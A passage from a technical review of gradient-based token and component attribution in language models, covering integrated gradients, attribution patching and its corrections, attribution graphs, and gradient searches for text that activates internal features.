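| $4t - 3t^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Replacing the token with one at 2 raises the output of one model by 1 and lowers the output of the other by 5. Both models give the token the same score, so any rule that predicts the direction from the score alone predicts a rise with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule is right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$, so its average accuracy over the two is $1/2$, the same as a coin toss.

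This theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that such models exist but doesn't show that a trained language model is one of them. Integrated gradients beat random in the insertion tests, so its scores can carry information about real models. But the theorem shows that the method's attractive mathematical properties are not enough reason to trust its scores.

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient norm or gradient × input because they are not complete. In the review example, the gradient × input scores add up to 4, while the difference from the baseline is 5. Exact single deletions aren't complete either, since their effects add up to 8. Methods the theorem doesn't cover can still give inaccurate scores, such as the −2 for "overall".

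Bilodeau and colleagues advise investigators to decide what they want to know about the model and then run it repeatedly to find out.

### Measuring replacements directly

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, follow essentially that approach. For a response $r$, they define the score of the token at position $i$ as

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r\mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w P(w\mid \text{rest of prompt})\;P(r\mid \text{prompt with } w \text{ at } i)}$$

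The bottom line averages over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the model finds it in that position. Replacements that produce strange text therefore have little effect on the average, but computing it requires running the model with every token in the vocabulary substituted at each position.

It also changes the meaning of importance. Suppose the response has probability 0.4 with the actual token and 0.2 with the only plausible alternative. If the model assigns the two tokens equal probability, the score is 0.29. If it assigns the actual token 99% probability given the rest of the prompt, the score is 0.005, although swapping the token would still halve the response's probability.

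Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with gradient × input and four other methods on six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Their method was usually the best or close to it. But they used only seven prompts, and their deletion test replaced tokens instead of removing them, which is similar to how they compute their score.

One example shows how an exact score can be used to improve a prompt. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with the word "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made the reply more likely. The model's top alternative suggested the word "Sentence". When "Sentence" replaced "Passage", the model clearly answered 1997.

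*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method that needs only the model's replies, so it works on models whose weights are secret. The method swaps each token for its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, samples many replies and checks whether the replies change by more than they normally vary. In one legal prompt, it flagged a person's name that should have been irrelevant. The results are better read as the effects of those particular swaps than of the very small changes they are meant to approximate, because Jia and colleagues found that even the nearest token is usually far away.

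### Reasoning text and training

Researchers have begun to use saliency scores to decide which parts of a model's written reasoning to keep or reinforce. To shorten reasoning, *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* scores each token by multiplying the gradient by the token's internal state at each layer, drops the lowest-scoring tokens, and trains the model on the shortened text.

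Unlike most work of this kind, the paper compares its estimated ranking of tokens with their exact effects. In a chain of 100 tokens, about 22 of the 30 tokens with the highest estimates would also be in the exact top 30, compared with 9 by chance. For the top half, the agreement was 81%, compared with 50% by chance. The gradient ranks replacement tokens much less accurately, but that task is harder because it requires finding a few good tokens among a hundred thousand rather than sorting a hundred or so into two groups. The check covered one model of 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. It also zeroed internal states and left the tokens in place, whereas the paper's method shortens the chain by removing tokens.

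The choice of score clearly affected the trained models. On school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the method shortened the reasoning by 21% and lowered accuracy by 2.4%. Pruning by gradient norm shortened it by only 9% and lowered accuracy by 11.9%. Some of that gap may be because the gradient norm came from a single layer, while the method's score came from all of them.

*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses saliency during reinforcement learning. The usual method, GRPO, rewards or penalises every token of a solution equally. GRAIL scores each token by the length of the entry-by-entry product of gradient and embedding, and gives more weight to tokens with high scores. Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, its average accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's.

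For two of the models, Pala and colleagues also varied which solutions received the weights:

| Model | GRPO | All solutions | Correct solutions only | Wrong solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 58.2% | 53.3% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.7% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 62.0% |

The main gains reported for these models are in the last column. On correct solutions, the scores made one model worse and barely helped the other, although we might expect them to help there too if they identified the tokens that produced an answer. Pala and colleagues suggest that the credit for a correct solution is spread over many steps, while an error is concentrated in a few, but they didn't test this by editing the steps. They acknowledge that the score is a first-order approximation that misses tokens that matter only in combination.

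The ablations don't include a control that trains with the same weights shuffled among the tokens, so it's unclear whether the gains depend on the scores or merely on uneven weights. They do show that the layer where the gradient is taken matters. With weights on all solutions, Qwen3-4B reached 58.2% when the gradient came from the input embeddings and 53.4% when it came from the second-to-last layer. This may be compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that first-order estimates become accurate in the later layers, because by then attention has copied much of a token's information to other positions. A late gradient may accurately predict the effect of changing what remains at the token's own position and still miss most of what the token contributed.

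## Estimating which internal components respond to a token edit

Changing "Barcelona" to "Beijing" in a prompt changes the activations of almost every model component that processes the edited token or a later one. Most of these changes hardly affect the answer. To find the few that matter, researchers change one component at a time and measure how the output responds. A gradient can estimate the results of all these experiments at once. Gradients are much better at this than at ranking replacement tokens, but they still miss some important components.

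### Activation patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used a pair of prompts that differ by one token. One gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and the other does the same for Beijing. The components could be neurons, which are the individual units of a feed-forward module, or attention heads, which are the units of an attention module, each with its own attention weights. Activation patching measures the exact effect of one component:

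1. Run the model on both prompts and save the component's activation (its output) each time.
2. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but replace the component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, and let the later layers recompute.
3. Record how much the output changes, for example the log-probability of "Spain".

Write $a$ for the activation on the Barcelona prompt, $a'$ for the one on the Beijing prompt, and $M$ for the output measure. The exact effect is

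$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component carries information about the city. Patching the city token's embedding reproduces the whole token edit.

The experiment can also be reversed by inserting Barcelona activations into the Beijing run. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to supply the country, replacing one head's activations in the Barcelona run changes little, but inserting one head's Barcelona activations into the Beijing run can restore the output "Spain".

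Each component needs its own forward pass, and a neuron counts as a separate component at every position in the text. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons counted this way on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### The linear estimate

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a first-order estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M$$

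This formula is the same as the one for replacing a token, except that it uses activations instead of embeddings. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component.

A single head or neuron usually contributes a small part of what the later layers read, so replacing it is a much smaller step than replacing a token. Zhang and Wang found that gradients estimate the effects of smaller steps more accurately. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, the median error was 4% of the effect for attention heads but 45% for the model's whole internal state at one position. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into parts that are mostly inactive, to split the internal state in two layers of GPT-2 into 24,576 features per layer. About 2,500 features in each layer had a measurable exact effect, and for those the estimated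 and exact effects had a correlation above 0.999.

For neurons, the error depends on where the patch goes. On Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when Zhang and Wang patched the number entering a neuron's activation function and 4% when they patched the number leaving it. The exact effect is the same for both patches, so most of the difference must come from the activation function.

That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that a neuron's own curvature gives little information about the error. By the chain rule, the activation function's curvature is multiplied by the output's slope with respect to the neuron before it affects the output. Their comparison of the two curvatures omits that factor. In any case, investigators can avoid most of this error by patching after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

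### Important components with small estimates

Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of their attribution patching estimates, then measure the exact effects in that order, starting with the largest. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary run, but an important component with a small estimate may never be measured. They found two common causes of these false negatives.

One is saturated attention. In the earlier example of a token whose share of the attention rises from 1% to 90%, the gradient predicted a gain of 0.07 instead of 0.89. The remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards. If $s_k$ is the weight on position $k$ and $s'_k$ is its value after the patch, the corrected estimate for a query is

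$$\hat\Delta = \sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_k}$$

A similar formula corrects the keys, summing over all the positions that read from each key. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its exact effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, making it −9.9, the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the exact effect.

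To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking it at that layer. If $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the component's score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat\Delta_\ell|$$

Suppose the neuron above is in a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is therefore (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1. The neuron no longer looks unimportant, though the exact match is a coincidence.

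Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both remedies AtP\*, and they tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Ordinary attribution patching already found the most important components with less computation than alternatives such as patching random groups of components. For attention on the city prompts, recomputing the weights gave most of the further improvement. Blocking layers corrected the worst underestimates for neurons, but it requires an extra backward pass for each layer. It also helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

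The shortlist may still omit some important components. To put an upper limit on their possible effects, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components not on the shortlist. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the component's effect, assuming that the effects of separate components roughly add up.

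### The size of the errors

Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects on fourteen combinations of model and task, using three tasks. In the name task, the model should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the year task, a war begins in a given year and the model should complete a later year. The third task is recalling facts. The edit swapped names in the name task and put a random token at a fixed position in the other two.

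The main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. The 7% is doubtful because it comes from the year task on Gemma-2-2B, which splits the two-digit numbers the task depends on into separate tokens. The next lowest figure is 15%. The table shows nine of the combinations, with the share of the true top five heads that were also in the estimated top five.

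| Task | Model | Error on the top five | Top five found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18% | 88% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 87% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22% | 82% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 78% |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 36% | 74% |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44% | 70% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 47% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 46% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 69% | 31% |

The accuracy of the estimates depended more on the task than on the size of the model. The estimates identified about four of the five most important heads in the name task, but only about two in factual recall. The type of edit may explain part of this difference, because the name task swapped one name for another, which is a more natural edit than the random token used in factual recall.

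The estimate ranked the full set of heads better than these figures suggest. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over the prompts and measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the estimate put 68% to 86% of pairs in the right order. This averaged ranking can be good even when results on individual prompts are poor. The highest $\tau$ came from factual recall on Gemma-2-2B, where the estimate found fewer than half of the top five heads on a typical prompt.

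In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 was a false negative on the name task. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but its estimated effect was 0.174, which ranked 27th. Researchers looking for a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, would have left this head out if they had chosen the 20 heads with the largest estimated effects.

### Predicting and correcting the error

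The main part of the error is usually the curvature term from Taylor's theorem, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta = a'-a$. Computing the whole Hessian $H$ would be impractical, but the term requires only the product $H\delta$. A second backward pass supplies it by differentiating $\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score:

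$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A high score means the estimate is unreliable. For the loss $-x+0.3x^2$ used earlier, the score is 0.03 for a step of 0.1, where the estimate is nearly exact, and 1.2 for a step of 4, where the estimate has the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of them, including 89% of those that were off by more than half (its recall). Of the flagged estimates, 36% were off by that much (its precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates had such large errors, compared with only about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is sound, but a high one is mainly a reason to check the estimate. The score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly when the smallest quarter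 of either steps or effects was excluded.

The same curvature term can correct the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The correction reduced the typical error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before the activation function. Neurons patched after the activation function had little error to remove. The correction also raised the misjudged GPT-2 head from 27th to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so an investigator using the threshold would have checked it.

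Zhang and Wang also compared the curvature correction with AtP\*, which they had to rebuild from its published description. On Pythia-410M, AtP\* lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the curvature correction lowered it to 1.0%. For neurons patched before the activation function, AtP\* lowered the error only from 35% to 34%, while the curvature correction lowered it to 12%. They also tested Edin and colleagues' method, which adjusts the gradient for attention self-repair, and it increased the error on the top five heads in 12 of 13 settings. But that method is meant to capture components acting together, whereas activation patching changes one component at a time.

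In the name task on Pythia-410M, the curvature correction raised the error on the top five from 22% to 47%. This can happen when the step is so long that the curvature at the start poorly predicts the curvature along the rest of the path. For example, suppose the output is $1-e^{-x}$, which rises and then levels off, and the patch moves $x$ from 0 to 4. The exact effect is 0.98 and the first-order estimate is 4. The curvature term is −8, so the corrected estimate is −4, which is further off and has the wrong sign.

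Splitting the patch into smaller steps and recomputing the slope and curvature for each solves this problem. Four steps give 0.78 in the example. On Pythia-410M, five steps lowered the error to 18%.

Integrated gradients should remove the error if it uses enough steps. In the name task on GPT-2, ten steps (applied to one head at a time) lowered the error from 18% to 3%. But in factual recall, ten steps lowered it only from 69% to 64% on Pythia-410M and from 52% to 41% on Gemma-2-2B. In the name task on Pythia-410M, 35 steps did no better than ten (18.5% versus 17.3%). Either the output changes too abruptly for 35 steps to capture, or the experiments didn't measure the estimated and exact effects in quite the same way. Gradual curvature therefore explains only a small part of the largest errors that Zhang and Wang report.

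### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take a different approach, which they call Guided-AP. They measure some components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates. This works because the errors follow patterns:

- A few components account for most of the error. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of it.
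- Errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign.
- A component that the gradient misjudges on one prompt is often misjudged in the same way on other prompts for the same task.

On a single prompt, the method makes 256 exact measurements in a layer. It uses 64 of them to check a sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, and adds the sample's median error to every estimate it doesn't check. It uses the other 192 to check the components with the largest estimates.

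The median works better than the mean here because a few errors are much larger than the rest. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9, adding the median, 0.02, improves most of the other estimates, while adding the mean, about 0.2, would make them much worse. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the components with the largest estimates instead, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

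On Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP left 17% to 26% less error than spending the same time on exact checks of the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. The table shows the results for the name task on Gemma-2-9B, with total error as a share of the total effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
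| With exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| With curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| With five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. In another of their tests, one Hessian product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, which run quickly in batches. A single Hessian product can cover all the components together, as Zhang and Wang describe, but each component's result then includes its interactions with the others. In the name task on Qwen3-8B, these interactions were typically 77 times as large as the component's own curvature when the calculation covered all 1,152 heads.

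Guided-AP helps only modestly on a single prompt. Ordinary attribution patching was already within 2% on these neurons, and exact checks of its largest estimates found nearly all of the top ten without the extra correction. The errors also tend to share a sign but don't always do so. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of them had the same sign in only about half of the cases.

Part of the shared error may come from rounding. Each exact effect is computed by subtracting the output of the same unpatched run, so a rounding error in that run shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final output with more digits, the gains on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%, so rounding can't explain all of them.

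The patterns across prompts are more useful for estimating a component's average effect on a task. Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects of some attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated the gradient's average error for each head, and used it to correct the average estimates on 100 new prompts. In factual recall, this lowered the error by 75% on one Qwen model and 79% on another, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Replacing the gradient estimates with the exact measurements from the first 50 prompts produced 6 to 15 times as much error as correcting them.

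The same correction made the averages 52% worse in the name task on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because they measured heads on the prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may differ from the errors elsewhere. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

### A robot model for which the estimate fails

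Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used attribution patching on two models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They edited the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, substituting more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

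In the part of the model that generates movements, the effect of each layer's attention output was estimated, and the exact effect was then measured for some of the layers. For GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were similar, at 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 for π0.5.

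The worst errors on π0.5 came from edits that reversed a direction in the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi inserted activations from the original instruction's run into the edited instruction's run, and measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration. In four layers, the exact effects were strongly negative, between about −0.05 and −0.35, so restoring the original activations brought the movement closer to the demonstration. The gradient estimates were slightly positive, at most 0.0013. Someone relying on these estimates would have concluded that the four layers had almost nothing to do with direction.

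Excluding the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25 and left the ordinary correlation at about 0.1. The estimate also understated the effects of most layers, especially early ones, which Wulff and Cangelosi attribute to the many nonlinear steps between an early layer and the output. They patched each layer's whole attention output, which is a larger change than patching a single head, but the estimate worked on GR00T N1.7 with the same kind of patch. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Good results on one model therefore don't guarantee good results on another, even with the same edits and the same kind of component.

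### Attribution graphs

Another way to deal with curvature is to hold parts of the model fixed so that the remaining effects are linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this to draw attribution graphs, which show how information flows from the tokens of one prompt to the model's answer.

They first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward modules. The substitute has millions of features, but only about one or two hundred are active on a typical token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a sport". For the prompt under study, they then fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. They also add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original, so that the altered model reproduces all the original activations on that prompt.

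With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to it. A backward pass computes the slope, with the gradient blocked at the parts that are fixed. This is gradient × input for internal features, but here the contributions add up exactly. The only remaining nonlinearity is in the features themselves, each of which stays inactive until its input passes a threshold.

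*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, uses the same formula with the same kind of blocked gradients. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images. It also fixes each feature's on-or-off state, making the whole altered model linear around the prompt.

The contributions are exact only for the altered model. Suppose a position gives a token an attention weight of 0.5 and reads a value of 4 from it, so the token contributes 2. If an edit changes the value to 6 and the attention weight to 0.9, the contribution rises to 5.4, an increase of 3.4. The altered model keeps the weight at 0.5, so the predicted increase is only 1.

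Fixing the attention weights also means the explanation leaves out why the model attended to a token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

The omission is worse in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that respond to the text after "(B)", but it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

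The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even though it can matter that a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress those features. Nor do the graphs show where their error terms come from. When the model refused a request with scrambled spelling, nearly everything on the scrambled tokens was an error term, so the cause of the refusal couldn't be traced in the graph.

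To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and see whether later features and the answer respond as the graph predicts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The features for a sum ending in 5 became weaker, the features for the sum's approximate size hardly changed, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

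Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. When the same changes were made in the altered and original models, their effects one layer later had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two models, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

These checks are weaker than ordinary activation patching. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so the results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. They also kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, so a graph can pass these checks even if the effect of a token edit comes mainly from a change in attention.

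A separate test runs the substitute features in place of the feed-forward modules, without fixing the attention weights or adding error terms. In an 18-layer model, the largest set of features gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases.

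## Using gradients to write text that activates a feature or behaviour

Researchers can use a gradient to search for text that raises any smooth score computed inside a model. The score might be the activation of an internal feature, such as a neuron or a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. The search uses the gradient to make a first-order estimate of how much each token swap would raise the score, then tests swaps with high estimates. The resulting text is a clue to what the feature responds to.

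The usual way to get such clues is to run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages where the feature is most active. One run covers thousands of features, but it takes a lot of computation if you only want to study one. Cardoso and colleagues point out that this method also makes it hard to separate properties that tend to occur together in the collection, such as a topic and a language.

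Most features are inactive on most text. An inactive feature outputs zero, and a small change leaves it at zero, so the gradient gives every token swap an estimated effect of zero. A search can avoid this by maximising the feature's value before the activation threshold is applied.

### Strong activation or fluent text

A search that only maximises activation tends to produce gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore subtract a penalty for unlikely text:

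$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,C(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on the prompt $t$, $C(t)$ is the model's average loss per token on that prompt, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters. The search, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each for a different $\lambda$. In each round, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt, drawing the replacements from the gradient's top 512 tokens at each position. It then runs the model on all 256 copies and keeps the best one for each $\lambda$. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt to avoid getting stuck. GCG is the special case with one prompt and no fluency penalty.

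Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example". The search found triggers that a scan of ordinary text would probably miss, such as the misspelling "exmaple" and the odd combination "i.e. for example". Its prompts that were about as fluent as ordinary text activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the most activating passages from 500 million tokens of training text.

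But the result depended heavily on the random starting text. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Nearly all the texts that produced activations above 5 were phrases about examples, but many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. An investigator who ran the search only once and reached 2.4 could easily have misunderstood the neuron.

Thompson and colleagues also searched for text that moved the model's internal state in random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. With no limit on fluency, EPO beat the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When they counted only reasonably fluent prompts, the ordinary text did slightly better.

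Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found in *ContextBench* that it is still hard, even with the best current methods, to produce text that is both fluent and strongly activating. They improved EPO by having a language model write variations on the current prompts, and by keeping the most strongly activating tokens while a second model rewrites the text around them. Both changes add candidates that don't come from the gradient.

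### Combining gradients with beam search

Beam search, which needs no gradient, extends a set of texts with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeps the texts with the highest scores, and repeats. ADAPT, a method from Cardoso and colleagues, starts with several separate beam searches and then improves the results by swapping tokens. On average, the replacements come from the gradient in half of the swapping rounds and from the model's next-token predictions in the other half. ADAPT also keeps prompts from different beam searches in separate groups, so that variations on one early success don't displace the rest.

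Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They chose features that varied in how often they are active, how many different tokens trigger them, and how concentrated their activity is within a passage. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

| Method | Beat GCG | Beat beam search | Beat EPO |
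|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO. It ignored fluency, which EPO also optimises, and it counted the best of six independent GCG prompts, while EPO's six prompts tend to become variations on one.

GCG did better than beam search in the early layers, but it got worse with depth, and beam search did slightly better in the last layers. We would expect this if errors in the gradient's estimate build up over the layers between the token and the feature. The two methods also often failed on different features, which helps explain why combining them works. The experiments don't include ADAPT without its gradient rounds, so we can't tell how much the gradient adds.

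*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with a search that never computes a gradient through the transformer. The search samples the model's output once to learn what kinds of sequence are likely under the model, then uses those samples to find a prompt that would produce the desired behaviour. On small transformers trained on artificial sequences, it clearly beat GCG on some tasks and matched or trailed it on others. The method relies on a simple statistical description of the model that holds for these transformers, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

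### Where the helpful swaps rank

Cardoso and colleagues tested the gradient's ranking directly by replaying recorded GCG searches for 50 features. They drew 64 new swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and another 64 from the model's next-token predictions, then checked which swaps raised the activation.

Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 candidates ranked highest by the gradient, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. For example, if the upper and lower halves of a shortlist each contain ten helpful swaps, but the largest gain is 5 in the upper half and 2 in the lower, a search that tests them all and keeps the best will choose a swap from the upper half.

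When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from Gemma 2's whole vocabulary, they did find more helpful swaps among the better-ranked tokens. The even spread was within the shortlist of 1,024, which is the best 0.4% by estimate of about 256,000 tokens. For these features, the gradient can evidently separate promising groups of tokens from poor ones, but it is little help in choosing among the most promising tokens.

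The helpful swaps drawn from the model's predictions were concentrated at both ends of the gradient's ranking. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, and Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues such tokens. But language models often predict punctuation, so the test may have tried more tokens from the bottom of the ranking than from the middle, which could explain part of the concentration there. Dividing the number of helpful swaps by the number tried at each rank would show whether it does. Either way, some helpful tokens rank so low that a gradient shortlist would never include them.

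Leaving punctuation out of a prompt could make it less effective. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) removed each token in turn from prompts generated with GCG and measured how much the model's output changed. The most influential token was more often punctuation than any other kind of token. The same was true of ordinary prompts, partly because punctuation tends to come last, where tokens strongly influence what the model writes next.

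### Why repeated searches end in different places

Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, on 50 mostly difficult features from the later layers. Runs from the same prompt typically reached activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text generated by the model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

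GCG draws its candidates at random, so runs from the same starting text can get stuck at different texts that no single swap improves. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Replacing either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation, but replacing both might improve fluency and raise the activation.

In tests by Cardoso and colleagues, larger fluency penalties led to lower activations, although a penalty might be expected to steer the search away from such dead ends. A moderate penalty also didn't make the prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features by how clearly they showed what the feature responds to. GCG's scores were about the same with and without the penalty, and ADAPT's scores were significantly higher than GCG's. Without the penalty, prompts with stronger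 activations tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.645), so gibberish can still be informative if it activates the feature strongly enough.

### Limiting the predicted improvement

The search in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* starts with two copies of one token and replaces the second until the cosine similarity of the pair's internal states is in the target range. It limits the predicted improvement because the most negative gradients often failed to lower the loss in earlier layers. It rejects a step that fails a standard test with a threshold of 0.3, which in its usual form requires the loss to fall by at least 30% of the predicted amount. After each rejection, it multiplies the limit by 0.2.

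In the soup example, suppose the limit starts at 6 and the shortlist has room for one token. The search tries "blue", whose predicted improvement is 6, and rejects it because the loss rises. The limit drops to 1.2, so the search moves to "hot", whose predicted and actual improvements are both 1. It skips "cold", the best token, because its predicted improvement of 3 is now over the limit. The limit keeps the search from taking bad long steps, but it can also exclude good ones.

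With the limit in place, the experimenters found all the pairs they wanted up to a similarity of 0.8, but too few above that. Besides the long steps, the starting point may have contributed to the original problem. In early layers, two copies of a token probably have nearly identical internal states, so their cosine similarity is close to its maximum of 1. The slope is zero at the maximum, so almost all of a swap's effect comes from curvature. The states can be quite different in the last layer, where one pair of identical tokens in Mistral-7B had a similarity below 0.5.

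This search had trouble in early layers, while GCG did worse in late layers on the Gemma features. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the score and the starting text, as well as the number of layers between them.

### Sampling text instead of maximising a score

A sampler tries to produce many different texts, each with the right probability. The target distribution is

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{f(x)}}{Z}$$

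where $f$ might combine the text's log-probability under a language model with a bonus for being about a chosen topic. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but computing it would require running the model on every possible text. Samplers avoid this by starting from one text and repeatedly proposing an edit, which they either accept or reject.

In Gibbs-with-gradients, a method that Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, the first-order estimate decides which edits to propose. If $\tilde d(x,x')$ is the estimated change in $f$ when one token edit turns $x$ into $x'$, the probability of proposing that edit is

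$$q(x'\mid x) \propto e^{\tilde d(x,x')/2}$$

Halving the estimate makes the proposals less greedy, which matters because the sampler also needs a reasonable chance of proposing the way back. It then runs the model on the new text, computes the gradient there, and accepts the edit with probability

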